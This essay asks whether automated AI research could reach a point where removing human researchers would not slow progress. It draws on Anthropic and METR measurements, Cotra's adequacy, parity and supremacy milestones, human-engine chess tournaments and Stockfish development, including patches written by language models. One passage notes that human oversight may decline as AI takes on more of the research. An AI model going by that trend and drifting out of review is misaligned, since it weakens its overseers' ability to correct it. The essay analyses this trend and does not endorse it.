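# Can automated AI research reach a point where humans add nothing to progress?

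## What it means for humans to add nothing

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. The companies that build the strongest systems now use those systems to do much of the work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a code editor. The idea that this work could continue without people is older than the technology. In 1964, the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026).

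There may be a point at which removing the human researchers would not slow progress. It would lie between research that people do with AI's help and the runaway process that Good imagined. People often confuse claims about this point with two weaker claims, that AI does most of the work and that AI speeds it up. Both weaker claims can be true while every advance still depends on people.

### What researchers do, and which parts AI does

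Most projects repeat a loop in which someone picks a question, writes code to test an idea, runs the experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. Toner and colleagues, in a report from a 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divide these tasks between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor runs for crashes and assemble datasets. They also rank the work by how hard it looks to automate, from software and hardware engineering as the easiest, through conducting experiments and then coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership as the hardest.

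AI has come furthest at the lower end. According to *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Claude could also run experiments towards a goal that someone else had set. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and has it make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how slow the starting code is. The company's staff still had better research taste, the skill of judging which problems and approaches are worth pursuing and when to give one up.

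METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with access to Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the gain came from people using AI as a research assistant. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

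### The removal test

Whether people add anything to research depends on how much progress AI would make without them. If a laboratory makes P units of progress a year with its researchers, and would make Q units if AI replaced them all and did their tasks as well as it could, the marginal human contribution is P − Q, or (P − Q)/P as a fraction of the total. People add nothing when P − Q is zero, and they slow progress when it is negative.

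In her predictions for 2026, published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra defines "full automation" by what would happen if the leading AI company fired its entire technical staff. AI research would count as fully automated if the company's progress on relevant benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, then slowed by less than 25%. Cotra calls the number fairly arbitrary. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets the threshold at a slowdown of about 5%. Under both definitions, people could still contribute something, so a forecast of "full automation" is a weaker claim than a forecast that humans add nothing.

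The share of the work that AI does doesn't measure how much humans add. If agents in a laboratory wrote all the code and ran all the experiments, while a handful of people only chose which experiments to run, AI would do perhaps 99% of the work, counted in hours or lines of code. How much the people added would depend on how well AI could choose experiments in their place. If it would choose so badly that nothing useful came out, removing the people would end the laboratory's progress. If it would choose nearly as well as they do, removing them would make almost no difference, even though they had made every choice until then. The division of labour is the same in both cases. People may also go on doing half the work out of habit, or because nobody has tried the AI on it, and contribute very little.

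Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported a figure based on a scale of how far Claude directs each piece of work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a measure of how much AI research AI itself performs. The figure is useful to track, but it does not mean that 26% of the progress would continue without people. That share could be close to zero or well above 26%.

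People may also remain necessary even as AI does a rising share of the work. Toner and colleagues describe one possible future as an "expanding pie", in which researchers hand one task after another to AI but keep discovering that further progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. AI could do everything that researchers did in 2020, and people would still be central. In another of their models, AI takes over an ever larger fraction of the whole process and human involvement falls towards zero. The two futures would look much the same from outside for a good while. One sign that could distinguish them, according to the workshop report, is whether people at AI companies keep taking on new types of work as the old types disappear.

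How much AI speeds up researchers is a separate question from whether they still add anything. Uplift is how many times more a researcher produces with AI than without it. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR their uplift was about 12 on average. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated an uplift of roughly 10 by working backwards from the doubled pace of progress. Research also depends on computing power, so labour has to speed up by much more than a factor of two to double the output. She compares the effect to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, but the researchers are still taking part in the work. Uplift measures what people would lose without AI, so even an uplift of 100 would be compatible with AI that makes no progress by itself.

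### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra names three points that a field might pass on the way from needing people to being better off without them. She starts by observing that in every major sector of the economy, removing the humans would always have cut output to zero. In farming, for example, tractors, weeders and harvesters have transformed the work, but if nobody could do any of it, the machines would stand idle and people would starve, just as they would have a thousand years ago.

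Adequacy is the first point at which the loss falls below 100%, because machines alone can make some progress, however slow and wasteful. Earlier in 2026, Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that if agents replaced all the human researchers, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she was unsure, because tens of thousands of agents writing a lot of bad code might still advance the field a little over years. Adequacy would also be easy to miss, since no company would hand its research to AI as soon as AI could barely manage it.

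A field reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the people. Humans may still be better at many important subtasks at that stage. Because software has long included some AI, "removing the AIs" needs a baseline. Redwood Research uses the AI of 2020, so at parity a company would do better to fire all the humans working in the field than to go back to 2020 AI. A field reaches supremacy once output would rise if the people left. Cotra compares this to chess, where she regards a human partner who defers to the computer on every move as dead weight. In early 2026 she expected AI research to pass all three points within roughly five years.

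The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines do not have to add up to 100%. On Cotra's farm, the loss without people is 100%, and she thinks yields would drop by well over 90% without machinery, so the two losses total more than 190%. Each input is close to useless without the other, so there is no sensible way to divide the harvest between the farmers and the tractors. The losses would sum to exactly 100% if people and machines worked on separate fields, and to less than that if each could largely cover for the other's absence.

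Parity can therefore be a weaker milestone than it sounds. If yields would fall by 95% without machines, farming would reach parity as soon as machines alone could bring in just over 5% of the harvest. Losing the farmers at that point would still cause a famine. Where people and machines depend heavily on each other, parity can arrive at almost the same time as adequacy.

### A worked example

Take an invented laboratory that makes 100 units of progress a year with people and AI together, and look at it at four stages.

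| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI | Loss from removing people | Loss from removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 5 | 90 | 95 | 10 |
| Parity | 50 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Past the 25% rule | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Supremacy | 103 | 5 | −3 | 95 |

At adequacy, removing the AI would barely slow the laboratory, but for the first time some progress would continue without the staff. At parity, removing the AI would now reduce progress slightly more than removing the staff, by 55 units compared with 50, but firing everyone would still halve the laboratory's progress. In the third row, Cotra's rule would count the laboratory as fully automated, although a fifth of its progress would still depend on people. Their contribution reaches zero somewhere between the third and fourth rows.

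People can make output worse, as in the last row, even if the AI is free to ignore them, because they cost money that could buy computing power and because work has to wait for them. Anthropic has already found that human review of code has become a bottleneck, which limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. The wait is worth it only as long as the reviewers catch mistakes that AI would miss.

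Each row sets that stage's total progress at 100, which hides growth between stages. If the laboratory made ten times as much progress at the third stage as at the second, the 20 units that people contribute at the third stage would equal 200 second-stage units, twice what the whole laboratory produced in a year at the second stage. The company would then have good reason to keep its researchers, even though their share of the progress had shrunk.

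METR's estimate can be used to place Anthropic roughly on the same scale. Benchmark scores there have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If AI were responsible for all of that acceleration, removing it would leave about 53 units out of 100, and parity would require AI alone to produce more than 53. METR credits AI with most of the acceleration rather than all of it, which raises the threshold somewhat. But Cotra points out that new ideas get harder to find as research uses up the easy ones, so unaided staff might no longer manage even the old pace, which would lower the threshold. If McCandlish's summary of METR's view is right, AI alone seems unlikely to exceed the threshold yet.

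Nobody can fill in the "without people" column for a real company, since no company will dismiss its researchers to find out. The answer would also depend on details that the short definitions leave open, such as how long the test lasts and who has to leave. Over a month, agents might continue experiments that people had planned, and the laboratory would look far more automated than it would over two years. Cotra's rule removes the technical staff, while Redwood Research counts everyone who can program or has done machine learning research, which could include a good part of the management. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considered the larger question of when AI could sustain itself without any humans, and expected a period when people still did odd tasks and nobody could be sure how replaceable they were. A research laboratory could well go through a similar period.

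### Speed, goals and the thing being improved

People who add nothing to the pace of research could still decide what the research is for. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra pictured fully automated research as human researchers setting broad goals, such as finding algorithms that learn from less data, for thousands of agents that would run the experiments. Setting those goals is partly a matter of research taste, which the removal test counts because a poor choice of direction slows progress. It also involves deciding what an AI system should be used for, which risks are acceptable and when to stop. The removal test cannot capture the value of these decisions because it takes the measure of progress as given. For example, a manager who halts a dangerous training run is doing their job, even though it lowers the laboratory's output.

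A company could therefore pass supremacy and keep people in charge, though its research would be slower. People could also lose control of the goals long before supremacy, while the work still needed them. Toner and colleagues think human oversight would probably decline as AI took on more of the research, because people would have less time for review and could follow less of the work, and competition would push companies to move fast regardless.

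The result of the test also depends on what counts as part of the field. Cotra separates AI research from AI production, meaning the chips, factories and power plants that AI runs on, and expects production to pass the three points later. A laboratory might lose nothing if its researchers left and still depend on thousands of people who make chips and keep the electricity running.

Doing a task and improving the system that does it are also different fields, and AI can be superhuman in one without being much use in the other. In Anthropic's speed-up test, Claude beat skilled people by a wide margin at making training code faster, but people had set the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor entirely on its own, and wrote in mid-2026 that it had not reached that stage. A chess program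 is a simpler example. It can beat every human player, but it won't get stronger unless someone rewrites its code or an automated process trains it further.

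## Do human partners still help chess engines play?

Chess organisers have come close to running the removal test by letting chess engines, the programs that choose moves, enter the same tournaments as people who play with an engine's help. People clearly improved an engine's play in the earlier results, but nobody can measure their effect in the latest ones.

### Freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and he then proposed that people and machines play as partners. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". He tried the idea, which he called Advanced Chess, in a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. The match ended 3–3, but it couldn't show what the person added because both players had an engine.

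The first PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament, held online in 2005, let anyone enter with any help they liked, and two American amateurs won. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), their ratings were 1685 and 1398, and they used four engines on three computers. They finished ahead of the Hydra machines, which ran on special-purpose chess hardware, and beat a grandmaster's computer-assisted team in the final. The winners were far weaker players than the grandmasters, so their skill presumably lay in running and comparing the engines.

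Unaided engines soon caught up. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes the qualifier for the sixth event, where 112 entrants competed for ten places. The engine Rybka came first, playing alone on 32 processors, and five of the ten qualifiers had no human partner. But about half of the entrants had let their engines play automatically, so unaided engines qualified at about the same rate as engines with human partners. Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich, had qualified as a human-engine player and won the final.

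The chess statistician Kenneth Regan compared the quality of moves rather than results. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events and 849 by computers in ordinary engine competitions of the same years. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices, but did slightly worse than the computers when Regan ranked performances by average error size. Some freestyle entrants were unaided engines, which makes the comparison less clear. The economist Tyler Cowen had used freestyle chess in a book as an example of people and machines working well together. He discussed Regan's data in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) and suggested that the turning point might be near.

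The best direct comparison comes from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 entrants all played each other. After 18 of the 29 rounds, human-engine teams had won 24 games against unaided engines, drawn 59 and lost 13 (Nickel 2014, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*). That is a score of about 56%, equivalent to a lead of about 40 points on the Elo scale, which predicts the score between two players from the difference in their ratings. The teams had played White, who moves first, more often than Black. With the colours evenly split, they would have scored about 54%, a lead of about 30 points. Luck could still explain the lead, since two equally strong sides would produce a split of wins at least as lopsided as 24 to 13 about one time in ten.

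Hardware also mattered. Two entrants ran a private engine called Cryptic on unusually powerful machines, and their games against the human-engine teams ended level, with four wins for each side and 22 draws. The teams could also use several computers and several engines at once, so their lead was not entirely due to people. Nickel credited people with choosing better long-term strategies, often from the opening onwards, and with comparing engines that disagreed. People could also prepare for a particular opponent. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, who finished second, chose an opening against one entrant because it was an automatic engine and therefore predictable. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reported that the winner was also a human-engine team.

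By 2017 the advantage had become too small to detect. An unaided engine called Zor won that year's Ultimate Challenge, and the best human-engine player, competing as Thomas A. Anderson, came third. Another entrant, Ozymandias, calculated in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* that after 20 rounds Zor had performed at a rating of 2600 and Anderson at 2589. An 11-point gap is too small to be meaningful over 20 games, especially as Ozymandias thought Zor had been lucky with its opponents. In a later forum thread, *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias wrote that a person with an engine still played better than an engine alone, but by so little that it was "more a question of style than one of strength".

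In chess, 16 years passed between the León match and the Freestyle Battle, so the partnership lasted longer than the writer Gwern thought possible. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports Gwern's claim that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years.

### When it pays to overrule an engine

A person who always plays the move an engine recommends will do as well as the engine, apart from the time they lose and any moves they enter wrongly. A person can do better than the engine only by sometimes choosing a different move.

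Let q be the share of these overrides in which the human's move really is better, a the average gain from a right override, and b the average loss from a wrong one. Each override then gains qa − (1 − q)b on average, which is positive only if

q > b/(a + b).

Suppose a right override adds 0.05 points to the player's expected score and a wrong one subtracts 0.15, where a win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point. The loss is larger because it is easier to spoil a position than to improve on a strong engine's move. Overriding then raises the expected score only if the player is right more than 0.15/0.20, or 75%, of the time. A player who is right 80% of the time gains an average of 0.01 points per override, while one who is right 60% of the time loses 0.03. If the thinking time lost to each override lowers the expected score by another 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.16/0.20, or 80%, and the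 better player no longer gains anything.

The threshold can be much lower when an engine rates several moves as equal. If the wrong choice among them loses only 0.005 and the right one gains 0.02, a player needs to be right just over 20% of the time. This may be why Nickel's list of ways to help an engine included choosing between moves the engine rated as equal.

As engines improve, q falls even if the human's judgement stays the same. Suppose an engine chooses a wrong move in 100 of 1,000 positions. Its human partner corrects 60 of these mistakes but also overrules 18 (2%) of the 900 good moves. So 60 of the 78 overrides are right, or 77%, just above the 75% threshold. If a new version of the engine makes only 10 mistakes, the same person corrects 6 of them and overrules about 20 of the 990 good moves, so only 23% of the overrides are right. With the gains and losses from the first example,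 the person used to add 0.3 points over the 1,000 positions and now loses 2.7.

The mistakes that remain are also harder to spot. In a game from the 2014 event, Erdogan Günes could have won by giving check with his queen, but he trusted several engines that rated the move as no better than a draw. When Nickel tested the position afterwards, Houdini, one of the top engines of the time, took 80 minutes to show the first faint sign that the check was good. Newer engines have also overturned old human analysis. jacksontomas, in *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, noted that players once spent dozens of hours with the engine Fritz 10 trying to prove a win, and that Stockfish 15 quickly refuted their work.

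People can protect themselves by checking their ideas more carefully and overruling the engine less often. This keeps q up but leaves fewer moves on which they could add anything.

### Correspondence chess

Human partners have their best chance in correspondence chess, because players have days to think about a move and losing time does them little harm. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, but players still used to lose fairly often. In the world championship final that began in 2009, one player lost six of his 16 games, according to ICCF's official table, *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final*.

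The 32nd final, which finished in 2022, had 119 draws in 136 games, or 87.5%, according to the chess blogger Tartajubow (2025). Players won few of the other 17 games by outplaying an opponent. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that one player forfeited nearly all his games, and that the 120 games without him included just one ordinary decisive result. It also reports that the champion, the American Jon Edwards, who drew fourteen games and won two, owed one win to that player's forfeits and the other to a clerical error. The clerical error shows that a human partner can lose a game the engine would have drawn.

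Draws have become more common since. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, wrote that around 98% of games in many tournaments end in draws. The 34th final began in December 2024. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, told the ICCF that players had finished 54% of its games by August 2026, all of them draws. Some of the remaining games may still have a winner, since a player pressing for a win has reason to play on.

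Edwards believes he still contributes. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards, 2023), he says that with White he looks for openings that lead to fixed pawn structures and long manoeuvring, even if the engine evaluates the position as equal (0.00). On the podcast Back in America, he described a months-long plan to move a single pawn, the kind of slow manoeuvre he thinks neural networks miss. He also warns against too much human influence, advising players not to let their preferences lead them into inferior openings. His own favourite defence in ordinary chess, the Kan Sicilian, risks a loss in correspondence play.

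His method fits the override condition quite well. A wrong choice between two level positions does little harm, so he doesn't need to be right very often. But a right choice also gains little, because the opponent has an engine too and can usually hold the draw. If a falls as fast as b, the threshold stays the same, but he gains less and less by meeting it. Neither of his two wins in the final is good evidence for the method. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards used one of his games from the final to show how hard it had become to win at that level.

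Less skilled players can apparently draw just by using an engine. Tartajubow, who wanted to test one, drew two correspondence games against an international master. Two games are weak evidence, but the results are what one would expect if the engine accounted for nearly all of the playing strength.

### Is the human "pure deadweight"?

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses chess as her example of supremacy and measures it by games won per dollar. She writes that unaided computers would "crush" human-computer teams, in which the human is "pure deadweight". On that measure she is almost certainly right, because an engine can play many games in the time a correspondence player spends on one, and it needs no wages.

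It is less clear that people add nothing to the quality of a single game when time is unlimited. Someone who rarely overrules the engine, and only with very good reason, should do about as well as the engine and might occasionally do better. The 2014 results suggest that people could still help much stronger engines, as long as the two made different mistakes. So one reader's argument in a comment on ChessBase's *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship* (2022) doesn't quite follow. The reader said that people could contribute in 2002, when the best players and engines were about equally strong, but that this had long since stopped being true.

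The draws limit how much skill can now affect results. If 98% of games end in draws, even a player who won all the remaining games would score only 51%, a lead of 7 Elo points. The human-engine teams of 2014 had a lead of 30 or 40 points. But this limit applies to differences between correspondence players, all of whom have engines. No engine plays in the championship without human help, so nobody knows whether one would do equally well. The games would end in the same draws whether humans contributed very little or nothing.

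A direct match could show whether a human partner still helps, but it would have to be long. Suppose a human-engine team won 1.5% of its games against the same engine playing alone, lost 0.5% and drew the rest. It would take around 800 games, about as many as in six championship finals, to be reasonably sure that the difference was not luck.

Human partners may also have nothing left to add. Many players think perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, when two engines that never make a losing mistake play each other, a human partner cannot improve either side's result, however well that person understands chess. AI research has no known equivalent of a perfect game, so the many draws are weak evidence that human contributions to research would disappear too.

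One way to deal with the draws is to score them differently. Nickel organised a 78-game correspondence tournament, starting in November 2025, to test a scoring system by the Slovenian physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win earns 5 points. A draw gives 3 points to the side with more material and 1 to the other, or 2 each if material is equal. This could expose small differences in skill, but it also rewards players for keeping material that may be useless. Another option, which the programmer Thomas Zipproth suggested after the 2017 event, is to make everyone start from risky openings. More games would then have a winner, but players would lose the choice of opening, which is where Edwards thinks people help most. A fair test would need to leave them that choice and give both sides the same engine, hardware and time, with a person on only one side.

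## Who improves chess engines?

People kept improving chess engines long after the engines had surpassed human players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counted about 11 years of further progress between the first superhuman engines and the strongest engine at the time, and engines have kept improving since. Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, is the easiest place to see who does what, because anyone can propose a change and the project publishes its test results.

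### How a change gets into Stockfish

Someone starts with an idea, such as having the engine spend less time on a certain kind of move. They edit a copy of the code and submit the change, called a patch, to Fishtest, Stockfish's testing system since 2013, which runs games on computers lent by volunteers. Under Stockfish's *Contributor Guidelines*, each patch should be as small as possible and contain only one idea. In the first round, the patched engine plays the current version, and each side has 10 seconds for the whole game plus a tenth of a second per move. A patch that passes goes to a second round with six times as much thinking time.

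Most patches change the engine's strength by a point or two of Elo at most, so it can take hundreds of thousands of games to tell a good one from a useless one. Playing that many for every patch would waste the volunteers' computing time. Fishtest therefore uses a sequential probability ratio test, which checks the results as they come in and stops once they are clear enough. In the short round, the test compares the hypothesis that the patch adds 0 points with the hypothesis that it adds 2. In the long round, the values are 0.5 and 2.5. The points are in "normalized Elo", a variant that Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* recommends because the expected length of a test then doesn't depend on how many games end in draws.

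As the games finish, Fishtest updates a number called the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = ln [P(results if the patch is worth e₁) / P(results if the patch is worth e₀)]

The number starts at zero, rises when the patched engine wins and falls when it loses. The patch passes if the number reaches +2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94.

These limits come from two error rates, which the forum thread *SPRT questions* gives as 5% each. The first, α, is the chance of passing a patch that is worth only e₀. The second, β, is the chance of failing a patch that is worth e₁. The upper limit is

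ln[(1 − β)/α] = ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94,

and the lower limit is the same number with a minus sign. So a patch passes once the results are 19 times as likely under the better hypothesis as under the worse one.

Even with a 5% error rate, most of the patches that pass the short round can be useless. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 patches, of which 20 are worth 2.5 points and the other 980 are worth nothing. The short round would pass nearly all of the good patches, but also 49 of the useless ones. The long round would keep about 19 of the good ones. A patch worth nothing falls below even the lower hypothesis of that round and has only about a 1% chance of passing, so on average fewer than one of the 49 would get through. The longer games also filter out changes that help only in fast games.

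Stockfish's maintainers review each patch that passes both rounds. According to the project's guidelines, they may still reject it, particularly if it makes the code much more complicated. People also oversee the tests. Fishtest has a more lenient setting for patches that simplify the code, which only have to show that they do no real harm. Contributors need approval to use this setting for anything else, so that it doesn't become, in the guidelines' words, "their preferred toy".

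### What the machines took over

Fishtest automated the measurement of a patch's value, but people still had to think of the patches, write them and decide whether a gain was worth the extra code. They also had to keep improving the testing system. The Stockfish 17.1 release, for instance, came with changes to Fishtest's server and a new program for running its games.

Automatic tuning also took over the job of setting many numbers in an engine's code that somebody once guessed, such as how far to search before giving up on a move. To tune one, Fishtest plays a pair of games between an engine with a slightly higher value and an engine with a slightly lower one, and moves the value a little towards the winner's. Suppose the value is 100, the two engines use 110 and 90, and the step size is 0.02 per net win. If the engine with 110 wins both games, the value moves to 100.04. The steps shrink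 over tens of thousands of games, and the value should settle near a good setting. The method can adjust many numbers at once. People choose which numbers to tune, how far each may move and how large the steps are, and under the guidelines they should stop a run if the values have barely changed after a few thousand games.

Evaluating positions took much more human work. An engine looks ahead through possible continuations and has to score the positions it reaches. For decades programmers wrote the scoring rules by hand, assigning points for features such as a safe king or an advanced pawn. In 2017 Google's DeepMind replaced such rules with a neural network in its program AlphaZero. According to Crowder (2018), AlphaZero started from the rules of chess, played 44 million games against itself in four hours and then beat Stockfish over 100 games, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Stockfish's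 supporters objected that the match allowed exactly one minute per move, so their engine could not divide its time as it normally would.

AlphaZero needed no human knowledge of chess strategy, which fits the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" that general methods with more computing power tend to win in the end. It did need people to design the network, the training procedure and the search. For example, one formula controls how readily the search tries moves that look worse at first:

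1.25 + ln[(N + 19,652)/19,652],

where N is the number of times the search has visited a position. The formula and its constants came from AlphaZero's designers. Language models have since started on this part of the work too. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compares the human-designed search in AlphaZero and similar programs with five search programs that language models developed from a minimal template.

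Stockfish got its own neural network in 2020, which made it noticeably stronger. The network, called NNUE, is small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. The programmer Yu Nasu first designed it for shogi, or Japanese chess. At first Stockfish used the network for some positions and hand-written evaluation rules for others. Version 16.1 dropped the last of those rules in 2024. So people stopped writing the evaluation rules, but the idea for replacing them came from a person working on another game, and other people had to adapt it to chess.

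The two versions released in 2026 give a good picture of the work that remains. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17. The developers gave its network a new kind of input that directly encodes which pieces are under threat, which they described in the release notes as "a massive community effort". They also automated the stages of a standard training recipe and used more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points more. The developers added inputs that describe pairs of pawns, removed threat inputs that proved redundant, and retired a second, smaller network. They also began to account in training for the rounding of the network's numbers during play, and used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions.

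Any chess player would recognise threats and pawn pairs. Programmers used to decide how many points such features were worth. Training now determines their value, and people choose the network's inputs and training data.

People also still submit small patches in the old way. In August 2026, Bartosz Paprzycki proposed fetching certain data from memory slightly earlier. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026) records that the patch passed the short test after 480,448 games, winning 950 more than it lost, a gain of about 0.7 Elo. Two weeks later, Robert Nurnberg simplified another recent change. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026), he made sure that the engine could still pass an automatic check of 61 positions with a forced checkmate within a few moves. Somebody had to decide that this standard mattered as well as Elo. But a name on a patch doesn't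 show how much an AI assistant helped the contributor, so these records cannot prove that a person had the idea.

Elo also doesn't reflect some weaknesses. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position where White has extra pieces but no way to break through. A person can see that Black will draw by moving the king back and forth, and can judge the position better than Stockfish. These positions, called fortresses, are probably so rare in engine games that a patch to handle them would gain little on Fishtest. Stockfish 18 handles them considerably better than earlier versions.

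### Faster computers or better software?

Some of the progress required no work from programmers, because a faster computer lets the same engine look further ahead. AI Impacts found that engines gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades and that hardware could account for roughly half of this, although the estimates were very noisy.

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered up to $10,000 for a better answer. He wanted to know how easily software improves, as a clue to what might happen once AI systems do AI research. He attributed progress to better software, bigger computers, and software that suits bigger computers. To separate the third cause from the first, he proposed two matches. One would measure how little of an old computer's power a new engine needs to beat an old engine that uses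 all of it. The other would measure how much computing power the old engine needs to beat the new one running on a modern computer. Suppose the new engine could win with 1% of the old computer's power, while the old engine needed 10,000 times the power of the modern computer. Better software would then be equivalent to a 100-fold increase in computing power on the old hardware and a 10,000-fold increase on the new, and the remaining factor of 100 would come from adapting to bigger computers.

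A user called hippke had already done something close to the first match, in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). He slowed down Stockfish 8, one of the last strong engines without a neural network, until it played at Kasparov's level, a rating of 2850. He estimated that a 486, a home computer processor from 1994, could run it at that level. In 1997, Deep Blue needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov. By this estimate, better software was equivalent to between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power. The result also appears in the academic literature, including the chess case study in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022).

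For the second match, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke first tried Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s. It lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish, so he could not measure the gap between them. He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to play equally well. Over the same eight years, the processor available for under $1,000 became about eight times as fast, which raised the older version's rating by 189 Elo points.

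From this hippke concluded that hardware explained 30–50% of the progress. He divided 189 by the rating difference between the two versions, which was 379 points on an independent list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, where playing against earlier versions tends to exaggerate gains. But both differences appear to have been measured on equal hardware, so they already exclude the effect of faster computers. Total progress would then be 189 points plus the difference between versions, and hardware's share would be 33% on the independent list (189 of 568 points) and 23% in Stockfish's tests (189 of 820). Counting in doublings gives a similar answer. A factor of eight is three doublings and a factor of 32 is five, so hardware accounts for three of the eight doublings.

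Over longer periods the software looks even more important. The forum user syzygy (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, discussed a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish without a neural network. Both ran on the same hardware and Fruit had 1,000 times as much time, but Stockfish won easily.

People don't deserve all the credit for software gains, because some of those gains depended on better hardware. In the same thread, Matovic (*The future of computer chess*, 2025) objected that hardware and software evolve together and cannot be separated. New engines exploit large memories and modern processors, and programmers would have had no reason to write them that way in 1995. A reply to Christiano made a related point about Go. KataGo, a neural network program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core even when it barely looks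 ahead, and older programs can't match it even on large computing clusters. In the match, KataGo's advantage would count as software, but training the network took a great deal of modern hardware. Stockfish's software gains also depend on hardware, since a patch that improves the engine on any computer may have taken several hundred thousand games on Fishtest to find.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) examined how Stockfish's progress depends on research effort, measured by the number of Fishtest tests per day. It converted Elo gains into efficiency, meaning how much less computing power the engine needs to play equally well. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, a ratio that suggests each 1% of growth in testing brings 2.4% of growth in efficiency. A more careful model, which allows for improvements getting harder to find and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, put the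 long-run figure at 0.83%, with a standard error of 0.15. On that estimate, testing has to grow faster than the efficiency gains it produces. The evidence that testing affects progress was statistically significant but fairly weak, and people may have run more tests when they already had good ideas. The number of tests also combines people's ideas with volunteers' computing time, so it cannot show how progress would change if people stopped contributing but the same computing time was available.

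### Language models start writing the patches

Until recently, only people could do the thinking and programming. In 2025 the programmer Jost Triller tried to have language models do both for Stockfish. He discussed the results with another programmer, Matovic, in *ChatGPT usage in computer chess?*. The models proposed changes and wrote the code. Triller's scripts managed the files and ran a first round of games on a separate testing system, and he submitted the successful patches to Fishtest by hand. By late July, a few of about 500 patches had passed the short test (he listed three), but none had passed the long one. In early August, one patch passed the long test too.

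That patch won 82,891 games, lost 81,995 and drew 156,126. With half a point for each draw, its score was

(82,891 + 78,063)/321,012 = 0.5014,

and the corresponding difference in Elo is

400 × log₁₀(0.5014/0.4986) ≈ 1.

The margin of error is about 0.6 points either way. At roughly two minutes a game, the long test alone would have taken a single processor core more than a year. Fishtest's volunteers finished it in about two days while also running other people's tests.

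The gain is probably real, though it could be luck, because Triller had many attempts. A worthless patch would pass both tests about once in 1,700 tries. If all 500 patches had been worthless and had gone straight to Fishtest, the chance of at least one passing would have been about 26%. Triller's first round of games should have removed most of the weak patches beforehand, which makes luck much less likely.

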